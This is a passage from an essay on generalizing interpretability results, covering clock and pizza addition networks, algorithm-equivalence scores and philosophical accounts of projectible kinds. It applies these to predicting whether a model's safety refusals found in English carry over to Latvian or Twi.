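- They checked whether small changes to the representations of a and b affect the scores in the same way. For the pizza they should, because it only averages the two. The similarity was 99% in Model A and 33% in Model B.
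- They removed everything from the number representations except one or more circles. With three circles left, Model B still got every sum right, while Model A got 91.4%. With one circle left, Model A got 32.8%, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. Model B's accuracy didn't depend on a − b.

The last comparison is the most useful for an evaluator, because the formulas predict where a damaged network will fail, and Model A failed in that pattern. The distinction between the algorithms isn't always sharp, however. When Zhong and colleagues trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention, most clearly used one algorithm or the other, but some may have been hybrids that used the clock algorithm for some circles and the pizza algorithm for others.

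Knowing that a network is a "pizza" can also lead to wrong predictions about the intact network. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied constant-attention networks, which should use the pizza algorithm. Yet in their main example, the clock formula fit the complete scores better (R² of 0.98, against 0.86 for the pizza formula). The pizza formula fit better only when they isolated the part of the calculation that takes absolute values (0.99, against 0.85 for the clock).

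They traced the difference to a weaker signal in each neuron at twice its main frequency. This signal adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)), which supports the right answer most strongly where the pizza factor is close to 0. For a − b = 29 at frequency 1, −cos(w(a − b)) is about 0.999. With an invented weight of 0.2, the extra term would raise the factor from 0.03 to 0.23 for such pairs and lower it from 1 to 0.8 for pairs with a = b. So an evaluator who knew only the pizza formula would expect the intact network to be much weaker on near-opposite pairs than it is. Removing the extra signal could bring that weakness back.

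### One algorithm or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

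The theorem can't split 59 into smaller problems, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks do something similar but approximate. Each frequency gives high scores to a set of answers near the right one on that frequency's circle. These sets differ between frequencies, so when the network adds the scores, the right answer gets the highest total.

Their evidence comes from many networks with one to four layers. They fit simple waves to the neurons' inputs and replaced the neurons with the fitted versions, and in most settings the networks still got every sum right. For transformers, the fits in later layers also needed a wave in a + b, the quantity the clock computes. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts.

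This account is compatible with the differences that Zhong and colleagues reported. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of connected points that programmers can implement with different data structures. In an appendix, they suggest that researchers had disagreed partly because they didn't distinguish Marr's levels. They place their own algorithm at the computational level, but it describes how the networks solve the problem and so seems to belong at the algorithmic level. Researchers evidently can't use Marr's levels alone to decide how abstract an algorithm should be.

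They also tested a network that adds modulo 91 under noise and damage. Its loss stayed stable when they multiplied its weights by moderate random factors. They didn't compare clock and pizza networks in this way, so the test doesn't show that networks with the same abstract algorithm fail in the same way.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues make a stronger claim in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025). They argue that networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention both learn the pizza algorithm's disc, and that the clock algorithm "does not occur naturally in practice". Their claim is about what the networks learn as well as how finely to distinguish algorithms.

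Part of their argument is a theorem about neurons whose input is a wave in a plus a wave in b. If each neuron's two waves are aligned, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency form a disc, as in the pizza. If the waves are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the clock's circle. But the theorem assumes that neurons add a function of a to a function of b, while the clock multiplies the two. This assumption largely rules out the clock from the start, so the case against the clock depends on whether real neurons fit it.

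They offer several kinds of evidence that first-layer neurons do:

- In a pizza network and a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in such a group of neurons, and both groups formed a disc.
- They trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which pair (a, b) activates each neuron most. In both types of transformer, these pairs were mostly close to a = b. On a measure of the distance between distributions that is 0 for a perfect match, the two types were only 0.02 to 0.03 apart. Both were 0.17 to 0.21 away from a network without attention that receives a and b side by side.
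- They counted the holes in the shapes that the neurons' inputs form. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. Both types of transformer usually had a disc in the first layer and moved toward a circle later. The network without attention started with a torus.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count the torus as part of the same overall solution, because a disc is a flattened torus and all the networks end up mapping pairs of numbers to a circle. Networks that they count as the same therefore count as different when compared in more detail.

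Some of the original difference remains in their results. When they recalculated Zhong and colleagues' measures on many networks, neither measure always separated the two types of transformer. But on the measure based on small changes to a and b, the distance between the types was 0.77, which they label a very strong difference. They also found that a few first-layer neurons in the networks with ordinary attention respond to the clock's combined term. The two types seem to have similar geometry in the first layer but to differ in how their scores react to changes in the input. Predicting the effects of noise requires knowing how the scores react, and a shared disc doesn't explain why Model B withstood the loss of circles better than Model A.

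The 2023 and May 2025 papers mostly disagree about how finely to distinguish mechanisms. The December paper has a factual disagreement with Zhong and colleagues about whether ordinary attention leads networks to compute the sum of the angles before the first layer of neurons. Its evidence makes a pure clock at that point unlikely but doesn't show that the two types of network are interchangeable.

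### Comparing algorithms that nobody has described

All these researchers had to work out what the networks compute before they could compare them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid that first step. They call a description of a network's algorithm an interpretation, and they count two interpretations as equivalent if they have the same implementations, meaning that any network that runs one also runs the other.

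Nobody can list every implementation, so they estimate equivalence with a score called congruity:

1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter to the behavior. If the changes really are irrelevant, each variant still runs the original algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's internal activations into another's.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network, and repeat this many times.

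The score is 1 if a network is closer to its own variant only half the time, because nothing then distinguishes the two networks. The score is 0 if the network is always closer to its own variant, and 0.4 if the network is closer to its own variant in 80% of comparisons in both directions.

To test the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list before checking it. For example, one checks whether the steps between neighboring numbers are all equal, and another checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two algorithms look for repeated numbers without sorting. For each algorithm, they produced 100 transformers of varying sizes, all at least 96% accurate.

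Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Pairs with different algorithms from the sorting group averaged 0.43, while pairs from different groups averaged 0.01. Congruity can therefore detect broad similarity between algorithms as well as an exact match.

Knowing that two algorithms are broadly similar may not be enough to predict even their ordinary answers. For example, the algorithm that compares steps, taken literally, would accept a list of ten threes because every step is 0, while the algorithm that looks for alternating odd and even numbers would reject it. Both belong to the sorting group, and a test set of random lists would almost never include a list on which they disagree.

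Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the small and medium GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia models. Congruity matched this division, averaging 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them. Exceptions included a higher score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium. They conclude that, for this task, researchers can study the 160M Pythia model instead of the 2.8B one.

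This conclusion needs some caution because models in one family also share training data and many design choices, which could make their activations similar whether or not they run the same algorithm. The experiment with lists is better evidence that congruity tracks algorithms, because the researchers knew the algorithms and varied the networks' sizes.

The scores also have no fixed meaning across experiments. Sun and Toneva compared next-word prediction in GPT-2 with naming a word's part of speech in the same model and got a score of 0.48. That is slightly higher than the average for the sorting algorithms, although those all solve the same problem. An evaluator would need controls from the same setting to decide whether 0.48 is high.

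Researchers who use congruity must also choose how finely to compare algorithms. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the level of detail depends on which changes researchers make to produce the variants. If they change only parts that have no effect, they compare the algorithms in fine detail. If they also allow changes that alter the margins but not the answers, the clock and pizza algorithms could end up in the same class. Like the transfer test, congruity can't be used on refusals in a language until someone has run the model in that language.

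### Matching the level to the prediction

An evaluator can treat two cases as the same for a given prediction only if the differences they ignore at the chosen level wouldn't change the predicted outcome. They should then use that level for every pair of cases, as Bechtel and Mundale's advice on grain implies.

| Prediction | Sameness required | Example from the addition networks |
|---|---|---|
| The answer under normal conditions | Algorithm-level, provided that each step works on the new inputs | Clock and pizza networks both add correctly |
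| Which inputs have small margins | Algorithm-level, with steps detailed enough to calculate scores, plus a check for other signals | The pizza formula singles out near-opposite pairs, but a signal at twice the frequency can compensate |
| The effect of noise or damage | Implementation-level, with similar margins | The loss of one frequency can matter much more to a pizza than to a clock |
| The effect of changing a particular part | Implementation-level | Removing a circle affects only networks that use it |

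Requiring the same implementation for every prediction would be too strict. Two addition networks trained from different starting points may run the same procedure and add correctly, but use different frequencies. Under this requirement, evidence about one network would never extend to the other.

However, knowing how a network implements an algorithm can support claims about untested inputs that the abstract algorithm alone can't. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in their networks works like one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve. This let them use the weights alone to put an upper limit on the error in the main part of this calculation for every possible input, without running the network on all of them. The limits were loose, at 48 to 70% of the typical size of the result, compared with true errors of 3 to 5%. But they covered untested inputs without relying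 on any resemblance to the tested ones.

Suppose the model detects danger and then declines in both English and Latvian, but the score for "Sorry" exceeds the score for "Sure" by 5 in English and by only 0.5 in Latvian. The shared algorithm correctly predicts refusals in both languages. Then the developer compresses the weights to make the model cheaper to run, which lowers both margins by 1. The model still refuses in English but starts to answer in Latvian. An evaluator who tested the compressed model only in English would wrongly conclude that it still refuses in both. This is an example of the problem that the philosopher Jaegwon Kim saw in generalizing across things that do the same job by different means.

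Even if the model used the same heads and neurons in both languages, they might respond more weakly to Latvian, so the evaluator would also need to measure the margins by running the model on Latvian inputs. Without those measurements, a shared algorithm can support a claim about the model as tested, but that claim should not cover compressed, retrained or otherwise altered versions.

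## Choosing the class of inputs to which a result extends

An evaluator who limits the refusal claim to the model as tested still has to say which untested inputs the claim covers. This requires a category that includes both tested and untested inputs, and many categories fit the same test results. Philosophers call a category projectible if its observed members are good evidence about its unobserved members. "Emerald" is projectible for color, because a few hundred green emeralds are a good reason to expect the next one to be green. But if the first three people you ask in a room are all second children, you have no reason to expect the fourth to be one, so "person in this room" isn't projectible for birth order.

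### Grue, and a version for networks

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that a category can fit all the evidence without being projectible. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time, say midnight tonight, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If we project "green", we expect the first emerald examined tomorrow to be green, but if we project "grue", we expect it to be blue. The second prediction doesn't require any emerald to change color, because whether an emerald is grue depends on when it is examined as well as on its color.

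Goodman considered the objection that we need to refer to a time to define "grue" but not "green". He replied that this depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" apply to blue things examined before midnight and to green things not examined before midnight. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to refer to a time to define "green", as "examined before midnight and grue, or not examined before midnight and bleen".

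The same construction applies to a network. Suppose heads A and B responded to the danger in all 3,000 requests that an evaluator tested, and the model refused every time. Call a run in which A and B respond an M-run. Call a run an M\*-run if the evaluator tested its prompt and A and B responded, or if the evaluator didn't test its prompt and A and B didn't respond. All 3,000 runs were both M-runs and M\*-runs. An evaluator who projects M expects A and B to respond to the next untested dangerous request, while one who projects M\* expects them not to.

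We have good reason to reject M\*, because what a network computes depends on its weights and the prompt, and neither contains the evaluator's records. But this reason comes from knowing how networks work, not from the 3,000 results. There is also an exception when the test prompts share a format that real requests lack. The network can then respond to the format, and something like M\* could be true of it.

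An evaluator would not knowingly use M\* in a safety report but could adopt a similar category by accident. Suppose a sparse autoencoder produces a feature that is active on dangerous requests in English and on recipes in Latvian. An evaluator who has looked only at English prompts will label it "danger". The category "runs in which this feature is active" then looks simple because its definition refers to a single feature. It includes every tested refusal, but it also includes runs on harmless requests for recipes in Latvian.

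### What makes a category projectible

Goodman's answer was to prefer categories with a better record of use in prediction, a property he called entrenchment. People have used "green" in predictions many times and "grue" hardly ever, so we should prefer "green" when the two conflict. This helps less with networks, because most of the vocabulary of interpretability is only a few years old. Evaluators also borrow well-entrenched terms, such as "recognizes danger", but those terms became entrenched through predictions about people. A bilingual chemist who recognizes a dangerous request in English will also recognize it in Latvian, but that isn't evidence that a language model will.

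Goodman allowed new categories to gain support from more general ones. Suppose we have emptied several bags from a stack, and each contained marbles of a single color. If we then draw a red marble from a new bag, we can reasonably expect the rest of that bag to be red, even though we have made no earlier predictions about it. Goodman called the claim that each bag in the stack contains only one color an overhypothesis. An evaluator could use a similar claim about circuits. If, in most of the models researchers have checked, circuits found in English also account for refusals in other languages, the evaluator has some reason to expect the same of a new circuit found in English before testing it in those languages.

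W. V. Quine explained projectibility in terms of similarity. On this view, green emeralds form a natural kind, a group whose members really are alike, but a green emerald and a blue one aren't alike just because both are grue. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine suggests that natural selection gave us our basic sense of similarity, and that science gradually replaces it with standards based on theory. Our ancestors had to sort fruit and predators to survive, but nothing similar has prepared us to sort activations. A request and its translation look alike to us because they mean the same thing, but the model may process them very differently.

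Quine also noted that the complement of a projectible category usually isn't projectible. Things that aren't ravens, for example, don't form a kind the way ravens do. Evaluators could easily overlook this when heads A and B are inactive in three languages and the model gives harmful answers in all three. "Runs that don't use M" is still a poor category, because a model can fail to use M in many ways. In a fourth language where the heads are inactive, the model might refuse through another mechanism.

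On Richard Boyd's account, a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Boyd called these homeostatic property clusters. A member can lack some of the properties, just as a horse with three legs is still a horse. De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* applies the account to medicine. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells attack myelin, the insulation around nerve fibers. This process explains the loss of vision and the lesions on brain scans. It also explains why drugs that dampen the immune system help many patients and why disability usually grows over time. A doctor who has seen the scan can therefore predict things about the patient that no one has observed yet.

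On Boyd's account, M\* isn't a kind, because no mechanism makes heads respond on tested prompts but not on untested ones. The account also seems to support the evaluator's argument about Latvian. If M keeps a cluster of properties together, including the response of A and B, the rise in neurons C and the refusal, then finding some of these properties in Latvian is a reason to expect the others.

### Where convention enters

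Boyd wanted kinds whose boundaries don't depend on us. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that mechanisms can't supply such boundaries, because convention enters "partly but ineliminably" at three points.

We have to choose which mechanisms define a kind. Boyd's account leads to the rule that we should split a supposed kind if two mechanisms lie behind it, and merge two supposed kinds if one mechanism lies behind both. Craver's *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* discusses a well-known use of the rule, the inference that memory isn't a single kind because memory for skills and memory for facts can each be lost without the other. But most things are involved in many mechanisms, and the rule gives different results depending on which we consider. For example, people contract HIV in several ways, but the virus then damages the immune system in the same way. The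 routes matter for preventing infections, but someone who treats patients has reason to ignore them.

The same choice arises with language models. Suppose one round of training taught a model to refuse in both English and Latvian, but the refusals in the two languages depend on different attention heads. A developer deciding what training data to add might prefer to treat the refusals as one kind, because they came from the same training, while a developer deciding which heads to monitor would need to treat them as two, because they use different circuits.

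Whether two mechanisms are of the same type is also partly a matter of convention, because the answer depends on how finely we describe them. The blog post *In Response to Craver* (2016) summarizes Craver as holding that a coarse description can hide real subtypes, a fine one can make each mechanism "a kind unto itself", and we can choose a level in between only by reference to our purposes. Counting only the differences that have effects doesn't settle the level, because any difference we can detect has some effect. If an activation differs by 0.001 between two runs, the final logits will probably differ slightly too, and we can call that difference too small to matter only relative to our purposes.

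Third, where a mechanism ends depends on which phenomenon we choose to explain. Philosophers disagree about how much of the boundary is objective once we have made that choice, but Craver's argument relies only on the choice itself.

Craver accepts that there are "as many kinds as there are distinct and dissociable mechanistic entanglements", and that scientists choose among them for practical reasons. So two evaluators who disagree about whether English and Latvian refusals are the same kind can't settle it just by pointing to the mechanism, because they may disagree about which mechanism counts and how to describe it.

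De Canson replies that a limited dependence on our interests is harmless, because our interests only select among nested kinds that the world makes available. In one form of multiple sclerosis, the body partly repairs the myelin, so symptoms ease between attacks. In another form, the body doesn't repair it and symptoms never ease. Doctors sometimes classify these as one disease and sometimes as two, and de Canson sees no need for a deeper fact about which is right. But nobody can classify multiple sclerosis and heart disease as one disease, because no single mechanism underlies just those two.

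This is a good answer to the worry that any category will do, but the evaluator still has to choose one. The broad category supports the prediction that immune-dampening drugs may help, but not the prediction that a patient's symptoms will ease, which holds for only one of the forms. So a category can be projectible for one property and not for another. Kompella and Mahajan's results on Indian languages fit this pattern. The category "dangerous requests in an Indian language" looks projectible for the model's internal harm signal, which was nearly the same in every language, but less so for the route to refusal, which varied.

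An evaluator has already chosen a purpose, which is to predict refusals, and convention doesn't determine which category predicts them better. But M and M\* predict refusals equally well on all the evidence available before the new results come in.

### Stability without a mechanism

If kinds defined by mechanisms depend partly on convention, one option is to define kinds without mechanisms. In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2014) argues that a mechanism matters to prediction only because it keeps a cluster of properties stable, and that some clusters are stable without one. Elementary particles have fixed sets of properties that nothing seems to hold together. Two species of fruit fly can closely resemble each other even though they don't interbreed, partly because nothing has made them diverge since their common ancestor.

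Slater compares the required stability to a clique of friends. If you see Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall, Sarah and Tim are probably there too, though the group may soon leave. More exactly, a cluster K has what Slater calls cliquish stability if both of these hold:

1. For many smaller groups of properties S drawn from K, a thing that has S probably has K as a whole, meaning a good number of the properties in it.
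2. This would still be true if circumstances had been different in any way that matters to the field in question.

The second condition separates stable clusters from coincidences. Slater borrows an example from the philosopher Marc Lange. Anthropologists have believed that people of entirely Native American ancestry all have blood type O or A, because the small group that crossed from Siberia happened to lack the gene for type B. A warmer winter 12,000 years ago might have prevented this accident. But an emergency doctor can rely on the pattern, because it would survive any change the doctor cares about, such as an earlier transfusion.

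For refusals, K might contain these properties: A responds, B responds, C raises the score for "Sorry", the model refuses, and it refuses again when someone rewords the request. On English prompts, the first three may well indicate the other two. Cliquish stability for the evaluator's purposes requires that they would also have indicated the other two if the request had been in Latvian. That is exactly what the evaluator needs to know, but the definition doesn't provide a way to test it.

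Slater adds that a cluster may be stable only in certain contexts. The defining properties of some cell types occur together in the body but not in a Petri dish. Similarly, the refusal properties might occur together in short chats but not in prompts of 100,000 tokens.

Leaving out mechanisms also makes it harder to justify extending a new discovery to other members of a class. When Malcolm Burrows and Gregory Sutton reported in 2013 that a young planthopper has tiny interlocking gears on its hind legs, biologists could expect other young planthoppers of that species to have them. The gears were too intricate to be an accident, and whatever process built them in one insect would presumably build them in others. A stable cluster of *known* properties is no reason to expect that its members share a property nobody has looked for. Slater does allow that finding a mechanism can help scientists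 determine whether a cluster is stable, and this is the most useful role for M in the evaluator's argument. Evidence that A and B respond to the meaning of a request, and not to its wording, is a reason to think the cluster would still hold when the request is translated.

### Jade and the problem of several implementations

The accounts so far mostly assume that a single mechanism underlies the category. But the model in the last section detects danger with heads A and B in English and with heads E and F in Latvian. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* uses the standard example, pain, which might be a brain state in mammals, an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer, and a state of green slime in an extraterrestrial.

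Jerry Fodor and others had used this idea to argue that psychology doesn't reduce to neuroscience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes how Kim "stood the argument on its head". The key example in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) is jade. The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical structures. Suppose geologists examine thousands of jade samples, find them all green, and then learn that every sample was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but hardly any that nephrite is. "Jade is green" combines these two claims, and evidence for one doesn't carry over to the other.

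Kim's argument about the mind then runs as follows:

1. An instance of pain has the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it on that occasion.
2. If pain has very different realizers in different creatures, its instances have very different causal powers.
3. Observed members of a category are good evidence about the others only if they have similar causal powers.
4. So pain as such isn't projectible, although pain in humans may be.

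Kim concluded that such kinds are "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". McClamrock quotes this conclusion in *Emergence Unscathed* to reject it.

The evaluator's category "refusals by danger detection" could be like jade, which is one name for two different minerals. If every test was in English, the results support a claim about heads A and B. Calling heads E and F danger detectors too doesn't extend that evidence to them. Testing in both languages would help, but each set of heads would need enough tests of its own.

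Fodor replied in 1997 that "jade" is just a name for two minerals, whereas pain is a single state that can be physically realized in different ways. Whether generalizations about pain hold across creatures is then an empirical question, and Kim can't answer it in advance by pointing out that the creatures differ physically. Fodor thought that many sciences find reliable patterns across very different materials, but admitted he couldn't explain why.

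Weiskopf (2020), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, supports the claim that such patterns exist by comparing the early stages of vision in different species. Weiskopf argues that different physical mechanisms have converged on common functional properties, at more than one level of description. On this view, the similarity is not merely the result of using a description vague enough to fit any two animals.

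Ned Block, also writing in 1997, suggested part of an explanation. The laws of nature restrict how anything can do a given job, so different things that do the job will share some properties. Block called this the Disney Principle, because teacups think and talk in Disney films, but in reality anything that thinks needs far more structure than a teacup. The principle makes a multiply realized category projectible for those shared properties, though not for everything else. For example, any circuit that refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones on a varied test set must respond to something that separates the two kinds of request. That could be danger, alarming words or some other sign, so this constraint alone is too weak to predict how the circuit will respond to requests in Latvian.

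### How far shared training reaches

Training offers a stronger reason to expect different implementations to behave alike. If a developer penalizes harmful answers in English and in Latvian, training will adjust heads A and B until the model refuses in English, and heads E and F until it refuses in Latvian. Both circuits would then produce refusals because training corrected each one whenever its output missed the target. Similarly, birds and bats evolved flight separately, but both kinds of wing can support the animal's weight because animals whose wings failed to do so left fewer offspring.

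When two networks behave alike, their agreement extends mainly to what training corrected. A bird can grow a new feather, while a bat with a torn wing has to heal the skin, so wings aren't a good category for predicting recovery from damage. Similarly, the clock and pizza networks both add correctly because training pushed both toward correct sums. But training never removed one of the circles on which they represent numbers, and the two networks behave differently when one is removed.

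This limits an evaluator's inference in two ways. Training on refusals in English and Latvian does not directly select for any particular behavior in Twi, because no Twi answer affected the weights. It also does little to make the circuits alike in properties that hardly affect the training score, such as how well each one works after compression.

The results that Krasnodębska and colleagues reported for Llama 3.1 partly fit this account. Meta lists German, but not Latvian, among the model's supported languages, and the 8B version was about as safe in German as in English but far less safe in Latvian. In the 70B version, however, the gap between Latvian and English was much smaller, so the effects of training can extend well beyond the languages a developer targeted. The gap may be smaller because the larger model sends more Latvian requests through parts that training had shaped in other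 languages. If so, Latvian and English would share an implementation, and the evaluator wouldn't need the argument from training pressure.

An evaluator who relies on shared training to extend a result should find out what the training covered. If developers trained the model on dangerous requests in Latvian about weapons but not about fraud, the shared training supports a prediction about Latvian requests about weapons. A prediction about fraud requests in Latvian depends on the untested assumption that the Latvian circuit generalizes between topics as the English one does.

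### One prompt with two failure rates

Even good categories can give conflicting predictions, because every prompt belongs to many of them. This is the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of cases in which we measure how often an outcome occurs to estimate its probability in a new case. For example, an insurer estimating the chance that a particular 50-year-old smoker will die this year could use the death rate of 50-year-olds, of smokers, or of people in the same town.

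Consider a new dangerous request in Twi, on which heads A and B respond. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Class | Tests | Harmful answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit family: requests on which A and B respond | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Language group: languages that are rare in the training data | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Requests that belong to both | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

The new request belongs to both classes, but the evaluator has never tested a request that does. Hans Reichenbach described this situation in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) and pointed out that the mathematics of probability can't resolve it, because the rates for two classes don't determine the rate for their overlap. Here are three possibilities:

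- In rare languages, the model fails because A and B usually don't respond. When they do respond, as they do here, the rest of the circuit works as it does in English. The failure rate in the overlap is then about 0.2%.
- In rare languages, the model fails because the late route to refusal is weak, whichever heads detect the danger. The rate is then about 4%.
- In rare languages, other heads normally produce the refusal, and A and B suppress those heads without being able to replace them. The rate could then be 15%, far worse than in either class.

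Even exact failure rates for both whole classes wouldn't determine the rate in their overlap. Suppose the 0.2% and 4% included the overlap, and the overlap made up 1% of the circuit family and 10% of the language group. The overlap can't contain more failures than the whole circuit family, so its failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.2% / 1% = 20%.

Alan Hájek's *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) argues that the problem arises in the other main interpretations of probability as well as when probability is defined as frequency. If probabilities are degrees of belief, for instance, either a person may believe anything, and the theory offers no guidance, or their beliefs have to match the frequency in some class, which still has to be chosen. Hájek proposed treating probabilities as conditional from the start. "0.2%, given that A and B respond" and "4%, given that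 the language is rare" are then both correct and don't conflict. But an evaluator deciding whether to approve the model for users in Ghana needs the probability given *both* facts, which nobody has measured.

### Policies for choosing a rate

Several policies are possible, and they give very different answers for the Twi request:

| Policy | Estimated failure rate | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
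| Use the narrowest class with enough data | None until someone tests the overlap | Narrower classes are more relevant |
| Use the worst class | 4% | The overlap is no worse than the worse of its two classes |
| Average the two rates equally | 2.1% | Circuit and language matter equally |
| Pool all the tests | 0.55% | The number of tests reflects how relevant a class is |

The first policy, Reichenbach's, takes account of everything known about the case that the data can support. Its weakness is that one class doesn't always contain the other. If the evaluator had tested both "rare languages" and "Twi", Twi would be the narrower class. But the circuit family and the language group only partly overlap, so neither is narrower, and an evaluator following the policy can only collect more data. That may not take long. About 75 consecutive refusals on requests from the overlap would rule out a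 non-refusal rate of 4% with 95% confidence, although ruling out rates above 0.2% would take about 1,500.

Wesley Salmon proposed looking instead for the broadest class that is homogeneous, meaning that no further fact about its members would change the rate. A claim of "same mechanism" could support treating a class as homogeneous. If A and B's response makes the language irrelevant to whether the model refuses, the circuit family is homogeneous with respect to language, and 0.2% is the right estimate for Twi. But the evaluator needs evidence for that claim, and 10,000 tests in common languages don't provide it.

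Using the worst class suits safety work, where underestimating the failure rate is usually worse than overestimating it. It also removes the temptation to pick whichever class looks best. But 4% isn't a true upper bound, as the third possibility above shows. Using the worst class can also give too high an estimate when there are many classes. Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests in each of 30 languages, and the evaluator runs 100 tests in each. The chance that at least one language will show three or more failures is about 92%. An evaluator who uses the worst class would then report a failure rate of at least 3% because of noise alone.

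The problem is worse if grue-like classes are allowed. For example, the class "all requests on which the model has failed, plus this one" contains the Twi request and has an observed failure rate of 100%. To exclude such classes, the evaluator has to list the permitted classes before seeing the results and have a reason to think each one is projectible.

A weighted combination uses all the evidence, but the weights need a justification. Pooling gives the circuit family ten times the weight of the language group only because the evaluator ran ten times as many tests on it. A better method is to learn the weights from overlaps that someone has tested. Suppose A and B also respond to some requests in eight other rare languages, and the average failure rate on those requests is 0.6%. The evaluator can find the weight w for the circuit family by solving

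0.2w + 4(1 − w) = 0.6

which gives w ≈ 0.89. Applying this weight to Twi rests on an overhypothesis like the one about bags of marbles, that rare languages resemble one another in how much the circuit matters. A weighted average also always lies between the two original rates, so it can't predict an overlap that fails 15% of the time.

If the evaluator can't test in Twi at all, the weights from other languages are the best basis for an estimate, and the spread among the eight languages indicates how far off it might be. If the rates in those languages run from 0.1% to 3%, an average of 0.6% is a weak basis for approving the model. If the evaluator can test in Twi, they can report 4% as a provisional figure, without calling it an upper bound, and run the 75 requests.

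## Checking new inputs before their outcomes are known

An evaluator might try to show that M operates in Twi, and so predict refusals, before anyone has read a Twi answer. Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) uses animal research to explain why this is hard. Scientists give a chemical to rats because they can't ethically give it to people. The result applies to people only if the relevant mechanism is similar in both species. But to establish that, the scientists seem to need the knowledge about people that the rats were supposed to provide. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Unlike definitional circularity, it remains when the evaluator defines M better, because the evaluator still lacks evidence.

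*Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book, considers the simplest way out of the circle, which is to assume that two populations are alike until someone finds a relevant difference. This rule allows the most extrapolation when we know the least about the populations. An evaluator who has never looked at a Twi run knows of no difference between Twi and English, so the rule would allow extrapolating from one to the other. A week of studying Twi runs might reveal a relevant difference, and the rule would then no longer allow it.

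### Comparing the stages most likely to differ

Steel's remedy is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the steps of the mechanism in the population they can study, identify the steps where the other population is most likely to differ, and compare the two populations only at those steps.

The main example is aflatoxins, poisons that certain molds produce on food. They cause cancer in rats, but experiments found no such effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had higher rates of liver cancer, but hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer, was common in the same populations. So researchers wanted to know whether humans respond to aflatoxins more like rats or more like mice.

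The body processes aflatoxins in two phases. Phase I was similar in mice, rats and humans, though faster in mice. In phase II, mice detoxified the product of phase I very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat liver cells, the remaining compound bound to DNA, and these cells had unusually many mutations of a particular type. Researchers found the same type of mutation in human cells in a dish. Steel concludes that the rat is a better model for humans than the mouse, and reaching this conclusion did not require tracing aflatoxin's effects all the way to a tumor in a person.

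A late stage is especially informative if every route from cause to effect passes through it. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains that if exposure to the poison changes this stage in humans as it does in rats, researchers can ignore any differences at earlier stages, because those differences didn't stop the poison from affecting it.

For refusals, heads A and B resemble phase I. Kompella and Mahajan found that the later route to refusal can vary by language even when the harm signal doesn't. An evaluator who compares only the detection of danger could therefore make the same mistake as a scientist who compares only phase I and chooses the mouse. It is better to compare neurons C, but they are a bottleneck only if no other parts of the network can produce or block a refusal, and the evaluator has to check that in English by ablation.

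Even with a perfect match at C, Steel's method can extend only the claim that one thing influences another, not an estimate of how strongly. It could show that danger in a Twi request makes a refusal more likely, but not that the model refuses 99% of the time. The last step, from C to the answer, is also still an assumption. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, adds that different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities, so a match in the observed effects doesn't show that the mechanisms are the same. This matters mainly to an evaluator who wants to predict the effect of disabling a part such as head A.

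Khosrowi's main objection concerns effects that nobody has produced yet. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and developed cancer, and the question was what had caused it. Policymakers usually need to predict an effect before it has happened. Suppose free bed nets treated with insecticide reduced malaria in one region, and officials want to know whether they would do the same in another region where nobody has handed them out. The effect depends on whether people hang the nets over their beds, and some people elsewhere have used them for fishing. Because no one in the second region has a net, officials can't learn from statistics how people there would use them, and they would have to hand some out to find out, which is the experiment they wanted to avoid.

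The objection applies to statistics that researchers collect without intervening. Khosrowi acknowledges that officials could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes, or ask people what they would do with a net. Each would provide evidence about part of the mechanism without producing the final effect.

### What changes when the target is a network

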